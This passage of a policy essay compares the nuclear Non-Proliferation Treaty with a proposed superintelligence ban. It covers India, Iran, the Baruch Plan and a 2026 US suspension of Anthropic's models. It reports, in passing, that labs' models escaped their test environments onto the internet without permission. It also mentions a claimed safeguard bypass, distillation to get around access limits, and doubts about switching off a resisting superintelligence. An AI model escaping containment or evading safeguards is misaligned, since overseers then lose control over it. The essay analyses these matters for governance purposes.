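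The war with Iran and the treaty's inequality are partly connected. The treaty allows the United States to have nuclear weapons, and Israel has them outside the treaty. In June 2025 the two countries together bombed inspected sites in Iran, a non-nuclear member, and Rauf reports further strikes in February, March and April 2026. The treaty's institutions penalized neither country. Part of Iran's complaint in New York was that the rules protect some states better than others.

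### India's exemption and Israel's arsenal

Governments outside the treaty have sometimes received better treatment than those inside it. After India's first nuclear test in 1974, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their controls. From 1992 its members refused to sell reactors or fuel to any country that did not accept inspection of all its nuclear facilities, except the five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognizes. On 6 September 2008 the group exempted India from this rule after heavy American lobbying, despite resistance from Austria, Ireland and New Zealand. India promised to separate its civil plants from its military ones, opened 14 of its 22 reactors to inspectors and repeated its voluntary pledge not to test. It kept its weapons and did not open the other eight reactors to inspection.

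The exemption for India did not clearly violate Article III, which requires inspection only of the material and equipment that a supplier sells. It did contradict a 1995 decision on disarmament, in which the treaty's parties agreed that new nuclear supply should require full inspections and a legally binding renunciation of nuclear weapons. Non-nuclear states had agreed to make the treaty permanent partly in return for that decision, and in 2008 the exporters waived one of its terms for India, which had refused to join the treaty.

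Supporters of India's exemption argued that it brought more of the country's nuclear industry under inspection and that India had not spread nuclear technology to others. Critics replied that imported fuel would free India's own uranium for bombs. Both arguments have merit, but governments such as Brazil's learned from the exemption that a large enough country could have both nuclear weapons and nuclear trade.

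Israel has broken no promise under the treaty, because it never signed. Rauf cites an estimate that it has 80 to 90 warheads, which it does not acknowledge. Arab governments complain mainly about the United States, which sponsored the 1995 resolution and has since protected Israel from pressure to comply with it. In their closing statement in 2026, they regretted that the final draft contained none of their main demands.

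Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, also sees a double standard in the reaction to attacks. In Mehr News' *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*, he contrasts the nearly ten resolutions that IAEA bodies passed after Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq with their "deadly silence" about the larger strikes of 2025. Najafi was defending his government's refusal to admit inspectors, but the change he describes is real. In 1981 even the United States voted in the Security Council to condemn the Israeli attack.

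### What resentment has cost

None of these grievances has led a state to leave. From 1995 to 2026, the non-nuclear members accumulated well over 5,000 country-years of membership, and only one announced its withdrawal. If resentment had given each of them a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaving each year, about five or six would probably have left, and the chance of seeing at most one departure would have been only about 2 to 4 per cent. Resentment's effect on withdrawals must therefore have been very small.

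Several states joined the treaty while the promises were going unfulfilled. Cuba, which had long called the treaty discriminatory, joined in November 2002, five months after the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which it had promised to preserve.

Leaving the treaty is the form of protest with the worst consequences for a government, however, and resentful states can also do damage by staying and refusing new obligations. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy ruled out further restrictions under the treaty until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. Brazil has therefore not accepted the additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. Egypt also refuses it, citing Israel. Brazil's stated reason may be partly a pretext, since it enriches uranium and is developing a reactor for a submarine, and its navy does not want inspectors to examine its technology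 closely. But the broken promises strengthen Brazil's public case for refusing.

The nuclear treaty can survive with old rules because the physics of a bomb has not changed since 1968. AI training methods keep improving, so the parties to a superintelligence ban would have to keep tightening its limits for it to survive. If excluded states stayed in the ban but blocked every new restriction, as some do with the additional protocol, the ban could become useless even if no member left.

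### North Korea

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found discrepancies in its plutonium declarations, and the IAEA asked to see two more sites. In March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would withdraw, then suspended the notice one day before it took effect. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, it froze its reactors in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two new power reactors. That agreement collapsed late in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of a secret enrichment programme. On 10 January 2003 North Korea declared that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, because only one day of the old notice remained. It tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

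North Korea's government blamed American hostility and the IAEA's conduct for its withdrawal from the treaty. Unequal rules and the slow pace of disarmament were at most minor themes. North Korea had also been cheating on inspections while still a member, so its withdrawal is weak evidence that resentment drives other states out. The other parties have never agreed whether the withdrawal was valid.

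The number of nuclear-armed states has risen by only one since the parties extended the treaty in 1995. India and Pakistan tested openly in 1998, but both could already build bombs by 1995.

### Iran

Iran may become the second country to withdraw from the treaty. On 12 June 2025, the day before Israel began bombing, the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached its inspection agreement by failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Iran has since kept inspectors away from the bombed plants, and nobody outside the country knows how much of its enriched uranium survived. Before the attacks it had 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

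On 9 September 2026 the IAEA board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia, China and Niger against. The Arms Control Association expects the council to take no action, because Russia and China can veto it (*IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

Calls in Iran to leave the treaty grew during the autumn. *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (Khatiri 2026), a critical account reprinted by an Israeli news site, reports that the hardline Paydari Front demanded withdrawal on 24 October. The Front objected to the division between states with nuclear weapons and states without them, and argued that the recent wars proved Iran's need for a deterrent. Some members of parliament complained that Iran had never received the civil technology the treaty promised, and one, Kamran Ghazanfari, pointed to repeated threats of nuclear attack, as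 Gândul's *Iranul ia în calcul dezvoltarea bombei atomice* reports.

The treaty already had two classes of member when Iran ratified it in 1970, and Iran lived with that for more than half a century, so the war must account for most of the change. Iran can use the inequality to make an argument that other countries will recognise, but the attacks made the issue urgent.

On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, urged the authorities to consider withdrawing from the treaty. The foreign ministry replied that it had received no decision to withdraw and that Iran remains a party, according to Fakti's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*. Members of parliament have drafted and registered withdrawal bills, and Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the national security committee, says parliament will pass one quickly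 if the state decides to leave (TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*, 23 November). Even Russia, a friend of Iran, has no interest in Iran leaving, according to the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov (Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Багаи*).

The dispute over inspectors' access to Iran's bombed nuclear sites continues. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy 2026: *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Ten days later Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel 2026: *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*).

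His objection would also apply to a superintelligence ban, which would require governments to declare their large data centres and so tell their rivals where to strike. MIRI's draft treaty would allow attacks in extreme cases. After Iran's experience, a government outside the exempt group would want to know who could authorise an attack, and what would happen to a state that attacked without authorisation.

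### Whether disarmament makes others cooperate

Diplomats often claim that the five nuclear-weapon states could strengthen non-proliferation by disarming. After the 2026 conference, the United Nations' disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it "simply wrong" for them to expect other states to keep their obligations if they did not disarm. The American political scientist Jeffrey Knopf examined the claim in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (*International Security*, 2012).

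Knopf thought that both supporters and sceptics had been vague about how disarmament was supposed to affect proliferation. Disarmament might make non-nuclear states feel that the bargain was fair and that they owed something in return. It might strengthen the norm against nuclear weapons, or help officials who favour restraint to win arguments at home. It might also have no effect on governments that decide about the bomb based on their neighbours, and it could do harm if American allies lost confidence in the arsenal that protects them. Knopf expected disarmament to help modestly in some circumstances, but not to transform other states' behaviour.

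His argument is about what governments are likely to do, and history offers few clean tests of it. The closest is the period of 2009 and 2010, when President Obama committed the United States to seeking a world without nuclear weapons, New START followed, and the 2010 Review Conference succeeded. Yet in June 2010 Brazil and Turkey, neither of which has nuclear weapons, voted against new Security Council sanctions on Iran. They had just negotiated a fuel deal with Iran, so their votes may show only that they preferred their own diplomacy.

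Matthew Kroenig, another American political scientist, tested part of the question statistically in *US Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2016). He found no relationship between the size of the American arsenal and whether other states sought the bomb, or how they voted on non-proliferation in the Security Council. This counts against the idea that warhead numbers alone make other states cooperate. It is weaker evidence about broken promises, because a government could resent an abandoned treaty even while the arsenal was shrinking.

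On this evidence, keeping the promises would probably win more votes for stricter inspections than it would stop weapons programmes.

### What erosion would look like

Failed conferences and angry speeches are poor measures of the treaty's strength, since the parties had both in 1990 and still extended the treaty in 1995. If a state with no weapons programme, such as Mexico or Austria, left because of Article VI, that would be much stronger evidence that the treaty had weakened, because nobody could explain the departure as a step towards a bomb. A fall in the number of states with an additional protocol in force would also be serious, because governments would be taking back access they had already granted.

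An Iranian withdrawal would test whether other countries in the region stayed in the treaty. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, his country would follow as soon as possible. If Iran left and Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Egypt all kept accepting inspections, the treaty would have survived a second departure, as it survived North Korea's. If one of them began enriching uranium without inspectors, the cause would more likely be fear of Iran than anger at the five recognised nuclear powers.

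Votes on the IAEA's board already show some erosion of support for enforcing the treaty. In February 2006 the board reported Iran to the Security Council by 27 votes to 3, with Russia and China in favour, and the council went on to impose sanctions. In September 2026 the majority was only slightly smaller, and most of the non-nuclear states on the board still voted to uphold the ban. But Russia and China, both nuclear-weapon states, had stopped helping to enforce it and voted against.

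## What excluded states could be offered under a superintelligence ban

Non-nuclear states tolerated broken promises on disarmament partly because they already had the treaty's main benefit, which was that their neighbours had agreed not to build nuclear weapons. That made them safer whatever the five nuclear-weapon states did with their own arsenals. A superintelligence ban would also restrain the neighbours, but an exempt developer would go on building superintelligence itself. The excluded states would therefore depend on that developer's promises far more than Mexico or Sweden depended on the promise to disarm.

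The nuclear bargain offered peaceful technology to all states, protection to some, and a vague prospect that the nuclear powers' privilege would end. Its inspections fell almost entirely on the excluded states. An exempt AI developer could offer similar terms on each of these points, though they would not always be worth as much.

### Access without the means to build

A country can buy a power reactor without getting a bomb, because most reactors run on uranium too weakly enriched to make one. But reactors also produce plutonium, and India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied. After the test, exporting countries became very reluctant to sell equipment for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, but they kept selling reactors.

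The closest AI equivalent to a reactor is access to a model that runs on someone else's computers. The customer can query the model but never holds its weights, so it cannot remove the safeguards. MacAskill's draft offers compliant non-members this kind of access. In a defence of its own draft treaty, MIRI's technical governance team proposes also letting members use the coalition's supervised computing clusters for socially beneficial work. A hospital in Lagos could then train a model to read X-rays, while inspectors checked that nobody used the same chips for a forbidden training run.

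Access can still help users build what the ban forbids. A customer can collect a strong model's answers and train a weaker model to imitate them, and a model that writes good software can help its user design the next model. Developers add filters against dangerous uses, but the filters can fail. The American company Anthropic had testers attack the safeguards of its Fable 5 model for thousands of hours. None found a way to bypass them broadly, but in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic predicts that somebody eventually will and doubts that any developer can yet make a model fully resistant.

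Anthropic already provides AI in two classes. The public gets Fable 5, which passes questions about cybersecurity and biology to another model, Opus 4.8. Selected institutions get Mythos 5, a version without some of the safeguards. About 200 firms, including Apple and Microsoft, had access to Mythos by June 2026 (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). An excluded state would presumably get the public version, leaving its cyber defenders and vaccine researchers with the weaker tool in two fields where a stronger country could do the state great harm.

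A developer that releases a model's weights can never recall them, whereas a government that sells a reactor can still stop selling the fuel. Hatz notes that Sastry and colleagues, who proposed controlling AI through its hardware, found no direct nuclear parallel to this danger. The safest access is therefore access that the supplier can cut off at any moment, but this is also the kind an excluded state has most reason to distrust.

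### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. To be sure of complying, the company switched off both models for every customer but left its older models running. Anthropic understood that officials knew of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the technique exposed only a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. The government did not publish its order, so outsiders could not judge who was right.

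The Commerce Department probably relied on a 2018 export-control law that lets it tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Officials had often sent such letters about chips bound for China, but never one this broad. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

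The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to an approved list of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The controls stayed in place for every other organisation (Axios, 2026, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*). The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to approved partners. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both Anthropic models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

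In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government over future models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the restrictions. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and wanted the European Union to have its own AI.

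The order made no exception for allies. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but the order barred British users on the same terms as Russian ones. American organisations were the first to regain any access. Foreign customers received no notice or published reasons and had nobody to appeal to.

But the United States had made no treaty promise to these customers. If its officials were right about the flaw, it also had a reason that a safety regime would accept. It is better for an exempt developer to sometimes withdraw a safe model than to be unable to withdraw a dangerous one. The cut-off ended quickly, perhaps because American customers had lost the models too. A future order that stopped service only to foreigners would put much less pressure on the government to relent.

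A treaty could allow emergency measures but limit how long they last. MIRI's draft lets its technical body change the limits on AI training immediately when delay would be dangerous, but the change lasts only 30 days, and the governing council can end it sooner by objecting. A similar rule for access might let the supplier suspend a model immediately if it gave its reasons to an outside panel, which could order it to restore service after a month. Anthropic also wanted decisions to block models to follow a transparent process set out in law.

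A country that relies on a foreign supplier can be cut off, as India was from American nuclear fuel. The United States agreed in 1963 to supply fuel for a power station at Tarapur, in western India, but a 1978 US law barred such exports to countries without full inspections. India regarded this as a broken contract. France took over in the early 1980s, so the reactors kept running. Since 2019 the IAEA has kept a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries whose suppliers cut them off.

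An excluded state would find it harder to replace an AI supplier than a nuclear fuel supplier, because the ban would leave only one developer of the most advanced systems. It could fall back on models that others had already published, since nobody can take those away. An AI version of the fuel reserve would be a copy of each permitted model, running on computers in a third country under an international body. The exempt developer would have to hand over the weights, which could then be stolen from the reserve as well as from the developer.

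### Who could hold the sole owner to its word

Under MacAskill's draft, the project would promise not to use AI to violate a compliant country's sovereignty. This is a stronger formal assurance than non-nuclear states got in 1968, when the superpowers could not agree on a pledge not to attack them with nuclear weapons. But a state that distrusted one superpower could often turn to the other. Egypt sent home its Soviet military advisers in 1972 and had become an American partner by the end of the decade. If a single project owned the only superintelligence, a state that fell out with it would have no comparable alternative.

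In an AI policy discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations, one speaker pointed out that the United States dropped atomic bombs on cities only while no other country had them. But it did so in the first month of its monopoly, at the end of a world war. The monopoly lasted four more years, and President Truman did not use the bomb again, even when the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin. His restraint shows that a sole owner can hold back, but the people of Berlin had no way to make him do so.

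Some countries would keep some leverage over the owner. Russia, China and India have nuclear weapons, which would still deter an attack if Fearon is right that AGI will not overturn nuclear deterrence. Chip-making countries would have leverage as long as the project needed to replace chips that wore out or went out of date. MIRI stresses the need for replacement chips as a way to weaken outsiders, but it applies to an exempt developer as well. This leverage would shrink if the project stockpiled chips or used its AI to design its own supply chain. Kill switches and divided weights might help, but they have the weaknesses already described.

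The exempt developer could also help excluded countries secure their software. Mythos 5 is good at finding weaknesses in software, and Anthropic restricted it partly for that reason. A developer with a stronger model could use it to find flaws in other countries' banks, hospitals and power grids and help their engineers repair them. The repairs would last even if relations soured, but a later model might find flaws that the earlier one had missed, so the help would have to continue. An excluded government would also have to show a foreign developer exactly where it was vulnerable. I think a cautious government would accept this help for its hospitals but not for its army.

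### When the exemption would end

The Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no date or test for ending the five states' privilege. In a paper for a July 2026 workshop, Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, looked for a better model among agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, battleships, missile defence, climate and the ozone layer (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). None specifies conditions for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mainly cover states that want to leave early. Some had time limits, such as the fifteen years of the 1991 START treaty on American and Soviet nuclear forces, but a time limit can expire while the danger remains.

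Finke imagines an agreement among NATO countries and China that caps the computing power in a training run. He asks what should allow the parties to raise the cap, and grades the possible answers on four qualities.

| What would relax the limit | Tracks the real danger | Easy to verify | Leaves states free | Has precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreed condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
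| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A state's withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents for a time | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Of the possible conditions for raising the cap, only progress in safety and preparedness is closely related to the danger, and it is harder to verify than most of the others. Experts might disagree about whether a safety method worked, and governments might reject the experts' conclusions. The conditions could also be manipulated. Companies that wanted the cap raised would try to meet a condition's wording without meeting its purpose, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could stage an incident.

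Finke therefore proposes postponing the choice. The limits would apply at once for five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing them safely. These would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the organisation's proposal, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Finke adapts this approach from the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which states agreed to study the ozone layer before committing to protect it, but his parties would accept restrictions from the start.

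Finke would let a party leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events. He chose four months because the quickest build of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so the remaining parties could respond before an outsider caught up. He would drop the right to leave if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

His plan has an end date for the ban, but excluded states would be more interested in an end date for the exemption. If an unequal ban lapsed after five years, the exempt developer would have done five years of research forbidden to everyone else. The others could then compete only from far behind, so the threat to let the ban lapse would not worry the developer much. Excluded states would do better with a clause under which the exemption expired unless a majority of them renewed it, while the ban continued. In 1995 the non-nuclear states gave up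 the option of extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty for fixed periods, and that option had applied to the whole treaty, not just to the nuclear states' privileges.

The end date would also have to come early, because it would mean little once the developer had built a superintelligence. The five nuclear-weapon states can still dismantle their warheads, but nobody knows whether people could switch off a superintelligence that resisted, or how outsiders would force its owner to try. MacAskill's draft would replace its interim terms up to five years after AGI arrives, which may be too late. Finke's five-year period would begin with the agreement.

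A treaty could let other states earn the privilege instead of ending it. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has proposed a system modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in which only states with strong enough domestic regulation could hold powerful chips. An essay in *Foreign Affairs* described the idea in September 2026. This would answer Singh's complaint that the line between nuclear and non-nuclear states was arbitrary, because any government could pass the laws and qualify. The system suits chips better than superintelligence, though, because each additional developer of superintelligence would add to the risk of losing control. Existing developers would therefore have a defensible reason to keep raising the standard.

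### Who gets inspected

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the states that gave up the most also accept the most inspections. An AI ban could start out fairer, because inspectors would go where the chips are, and most of the chips are in the United States and China. Countries without large data centres would have little to inspect.

MIRI expects smaller countries to hesitate because monitoring would be expensive relative to their economies and they have less intelligence capacity of their own. It wants richer members to share the costs and do much of the early work before smaller states join. Any scheme that sorted users by nationality would also involve checks by ordinary companies. During the June order, for example, National Law Review advised firms that had built Fable 5 into their own software to find out whether foreign employees were using it indirectly.

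Hatz cites Baker (2023), who studied how the superpowers verified nuclear agreements and concluded that AI agreements might be no harder to verify if inspectors concentrated on chips and governments developed the methods in time. But chips are not radioactive, so a hidden store of them would be harder to detect than one of plutonium.

The exempt developer would be difficult to inspect. Trivedi wanted the same inspections for everyone, and an excluded government would probably ask to inspect the one laboratory that could endanger it. But the more closely foreign inspectors studied the laboratory's methods, the more people would know how to copy them. Hatz describes a similar problem from Ding's study of American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety. The more complex the safety technology, the more sensitive information each side had to reveal, and the more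 trust it needed.

Inspectors from excluded states could check how much computing power the project used, when it started a run, and whether it stopped when a safety test failed, while a smaller group under strict secrecy rules examined its methods. The excluded states would learn less than they wanted, but more than states without nuclear weapons, such as Mexico, can learn from the IAEA about American warheads.

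### Three states and one offer

Whether these terms would be enough depends on what a state could do if it refused them. The Netherlands, India and Ghana would receive very different offers under MacAskill's plan. The figures in the table are based on the assumptions that the project distributes a trillion dollars of profit in a year and the eight founders other than the United States share their 15 per cent equally.

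| | Netherlands | India | Ghana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the plan | Founder | Non-member in good standing | Non-member in good standing |
| Share of equity | 1.9%, paid for | 0.91%, free | 0.05%, free |
| Income in the year | $19 billion | $9.1 billion | $480 million |
| Income per person | about $1,040 | about $6 | about $14 |

**The Netherlands** would gain a seat on the board, a part of the divided weights and access to the kill switches. It would give up the right to train frontier models at home, a small loss because no Dutch company trains them. It would lose more in trade. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and under the plan the Netherlands would refuse to supply these machines to countries that were not in good standing, possibly including China.

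ASML also gives the Dutch government its bargaining power. MacAskill suggests that chip-making countries could threaten to withhold equipment from the United States or to sell it to China instead. The threat is real, but it would take effect slowly, because factories that already have the machines could keep using them for some time. Washington could also respond by withholding the American components that the machines contain. The threat would weaken as the project filled its data centres, so the Dutch would do best to settle their terms before the first large run. They have reason to ask for more than a board seat, because the June order treated Dutch users like other foreigners.

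India would gain access to restricted models, the right to trade in AI products, a promise to respect its sovereignty and a modest income. It would give up frontier training and could not count on buying frontier chips. It would have no vote unless it bought shares. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. If the project raised that much, a board seat, which requires a stake of more than 1 per cent, would cost India over $10 billion, roughly eight times the budget of its national AI programme.

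That programme had gathered about 38,000 AI processors of various makes by the end of 2025. If they were all as fast as Nvidia's H100 and ran together at full speed, they could finish a run of 10^24 operations, the upper limit in MIRI's draft, in about seven hours, and one of 10^27, MacAskill's limit, in about ten months. Real runs would take several times longer, because the chips are scattered and no large run uses its chips fully. But India is already close to being a threshold state for AI, and it is worth bargaining with because it could cross the line within a few years.

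India could also forbid its citizens to work for the project, close its market of 1.45 billion people to the project's products, or refuse inspectors. Refusing inspectors would be hard to punish, because India has nuclear weapons and few governments would want to try the harsher of MIRI's protective actions against it. India's weak point is its dependence on foreign chips. An embargo would not stop India at once, but its machines would fall further behind each year.

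Most of the terms that might attract India are non-financial. It would want China to accept the same inspections and someone other than the shareholders to decide who was in good standing. India won its own exemption from the nuclear trade rules in 2008, so it might also hold out for a place among the founders.

**Ghana** represents the many states with neither a vital industry nor nuclear weapons. It would probably sign, because it would give up almost nothing that it could do today and would gain some income, cheap access to models and whatever safety the ban provided. If the payments later stopped or the access shrank, it would have no way to make the project keep its promises.

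The main threat Ghana could make would be to host somebody else's project. MIRI worries that companies or governments could move forbidden research to countries outside the agreement, much as shipowners register vessels in countries with lax rules. Without chips, Ghana would attract few such projects, and hosting one could bring sanctions on a poor country. Ghana would therefore do better to ask for benefits that the exempt project could not withdraw, such as trained engineers, working clinics and money in advance, and to bargain jointly with other states in its position.

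If terms follow bargaining power, the Netherlands would get influence, India would get concessions, and Ghana would get whatever the others chose to give it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty worked in much the same way. Japan won better inspection terms and American protection, while most African states signed the standard text, and nearly all of them stayed in the treaty for half a century. But a nuclear-weapon state did not become more dangerous to Ghana by neglecting it, whereas an exempt developer that neglected its safety promises would endanger Ghana directly.

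### Is the nuclear comparison any use?

The *Foreign Affairs* essay that mentions Belfield's proposal argues against using the nuclear order as a template for AI at all. It gives some of the same reasons as the critics Hatz reviewed, such as AI's many uses and the difficulty of tracking it. It stresses that private companies build most AI, for profit, and move faster than governments can regulate.

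The essay also notes that no event like Hiroshima has yet turned fear of AI into political action. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all reported models that got out of their test environments and onto the internet without permission. These incidents alarmed officials in Washington, but they were remote from most people's lives and had caused no large-scale damage. According to the essay, they are unlikely to sustain public support for lasting controls.

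The paper also argues that admirers of the nuclear order give it too much credit. It attributes much of the treaty's apparent success to pressure, cost, changes of government and, in Iraq and Syria, Israeli air strikes. Determined states that could withstand pressure got the bomb anyway. Luck also played a large part in avoiding nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships.

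This is largely the history that the second view relies on, and it weakens proposals for compensation more than proposals for an unequal ban. If pressure and cost kept most states from the bomb, a planner could conclude that an AI ban needs pressure and costly chips. The essay's point about private companies is more serious for a superintelligence ban, because the June order shows that a government's dealings with one firm could directly decide what every other country received.

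In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, another September 2026 critique, published in War on the Rocks, Rebecca Gibbons grants that the comparison is useful in one respect. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide alone to release a model that others might use to harm millions. She adds that the harm from AI comes later, through people who use the model maliciously.

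Hatz's 2025 review also works fairly well as a reply to the critics of 2026. She concluded that comparing AI with nuclear technology often helps even where the two differ. Ideas such as deterrence and stability let people describe how the AI contest differs from the nuclear one. Failed schemes such as the Baruch Plan serve as warnings, and it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. The comparison also makes ambitious proposals respectable, because officials once seriously discussed handing atomic energy to an international body.

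One design in her review, the "NPT+" proposed by Emery-Xu and colleagues, uses the comparison in this looser way. It would let advanced AI spread to a limited number of states, with rules on its use and a system for sharing benefits. It keeps the idea of a bargain but drops the fixed list of states allowed to have the technology.

Hatz also reports a warning from Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the early plans for international control of atomic energy, that there was only one such episode, so it cannot show what usually happens. The same caution applies to the bargain of 1968. An excluded state can learn from it which promises to examine and what became of them once, but not how likely an AI developer would be to keep them.

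### How a government could test the offer

Much of this could be tested before anyone built a superintelligence. The United States could sign an agreement with Britain, India or both that guaranteed access to current models and allowed short emergency suspensions, subject to review by an outside panel. If it kept the agreement through another scare like the one in June, other governments would have some reason to trust its larger promises. If it refused to sign even that, they would have little reason to believe its promises about far more powerful systems.

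Inspections and kill switches could also be tested in advance. Dutch or Indian inspectors could check a training run in Texas, and the leaders of several countries could take part in a drill to halt one. A drill would not prove that the owner of a superintelligence would let other countries halt it, but a refusal to hold one would be some evidence that the owner would not.

India's terms for joining would be the hardest to discover, because in 1968 its officials had decided to stay out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty before the text was final. Negotiators could put India's published demands into a draft and see whether it signed. If it raised new objections, as its delegation had planned to do in 1968, better terms would probably not bring it in.

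## Whether an international consortium is easier to accept than a few states

A government that distrusts a foreign superpower might still trust a body it partly owned. A consortium of twenty governments could claim to hold the exemption from a superintelligence ban on behalf of all its members, whereas an exemption for the United States and China would go to the strongest states. Sceptics reply that one member would supply most of the consortium's money, chips and engineers, and would therefore control the exemption in practice.

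Governments argued over the same question in 1946, when the United States offered to put atomic energy under an international authority. They faced it again over communications satellites in the 1960s and still face it over the last stocks of the smallpox virus.

### An authority that would have owned the bomb

The American offer grew out of a report that the State Department commissioned early in 1946 from a group of experts led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the report's central idea was that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own the world's uranium and thorium mines, refine the ore and make all the material that could go into bombs. Its plants would be spread across many countries, so that no single state would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed. According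 to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report relied on openness and cooperation for enforcement rather than immediate punishment.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch made it tougher and friendlier to business. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed that the authority own or manage only activities dangerous to world security, and license and inspect the rest. It would also have the "sole and exclusive right" to do research on atomic explosives.

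That right would have made the authority an exempt developer, like the consortium that Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed for AI. Baruch argued that the authority's staff could recognise secret bomb work only if they knew more about bombs than anyone else. He also expected the monopoly to make inspection easier, because the mere existence of a dangerous plant outside the authority's control would be a violation. An AI consortium would have the same advantage if all its data centres were on a public list. Inspectors could then treat a very large training run anywhere else as a violation without determining its purpose.

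The United States would have given up its bombs near the end of the process. Baruch promised that it would stop making them, dispose of those it had and hand over its knowledge once a system of control, including punishments, was working effectively. He gave no date and made the promise subject to American constitutional processes. By contrast, one of the authority's first tasks would have been a survey of the world's uranium and thorium.

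The Soviet Union would therefore have had to disclose its deposits while the United States was still making bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet government's only two cards were American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress. Under the plan, it would have had to reveal both before the Americans decided whether to "continue to play the game". Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, since the United States could have stopped after the early stages at little loss.

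### The veto and the Soviet refusal

Baruch attracted more attention by trying to remove an open veto, which each permanent member of the Security Council holds. He did not want it to apply to penalties for atomic offences such as possessing a bomb illegally or seizing one of the authority's plants, because he argued that there would be no time for debate. A country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but he thought one that seized a plant could do it in twelve months. Spreading the plants around the world would have reassured the host countries but also given each a shorter route to a weapon.

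Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called the clause "unrealistic". Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann also thought it pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with or without the council's permission. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that it had little strategic value, and add that Baruch stressed it so heavily to the American public that he left himself almost no room to compromise.

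Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed disarmament before inspection, the reverse of the order the United States wanted. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. They would consider measures to check compliance only after that, according to a history published by OSTI, the US energy department's information office. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

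At the same meeting, the governments of Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, China and Mexico announced that they approved of the American proposals, according to a telegram from Smith, the US ambassador in Moscow. When the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted in December, ten of its twelve members were in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. This count explains much of the Soviet attachment to the veto, because without one, part-ownership would have given the Soviet government a seat but no way to stop a decision. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, predicted that any controlling organisation would be "in reality, probably… American".

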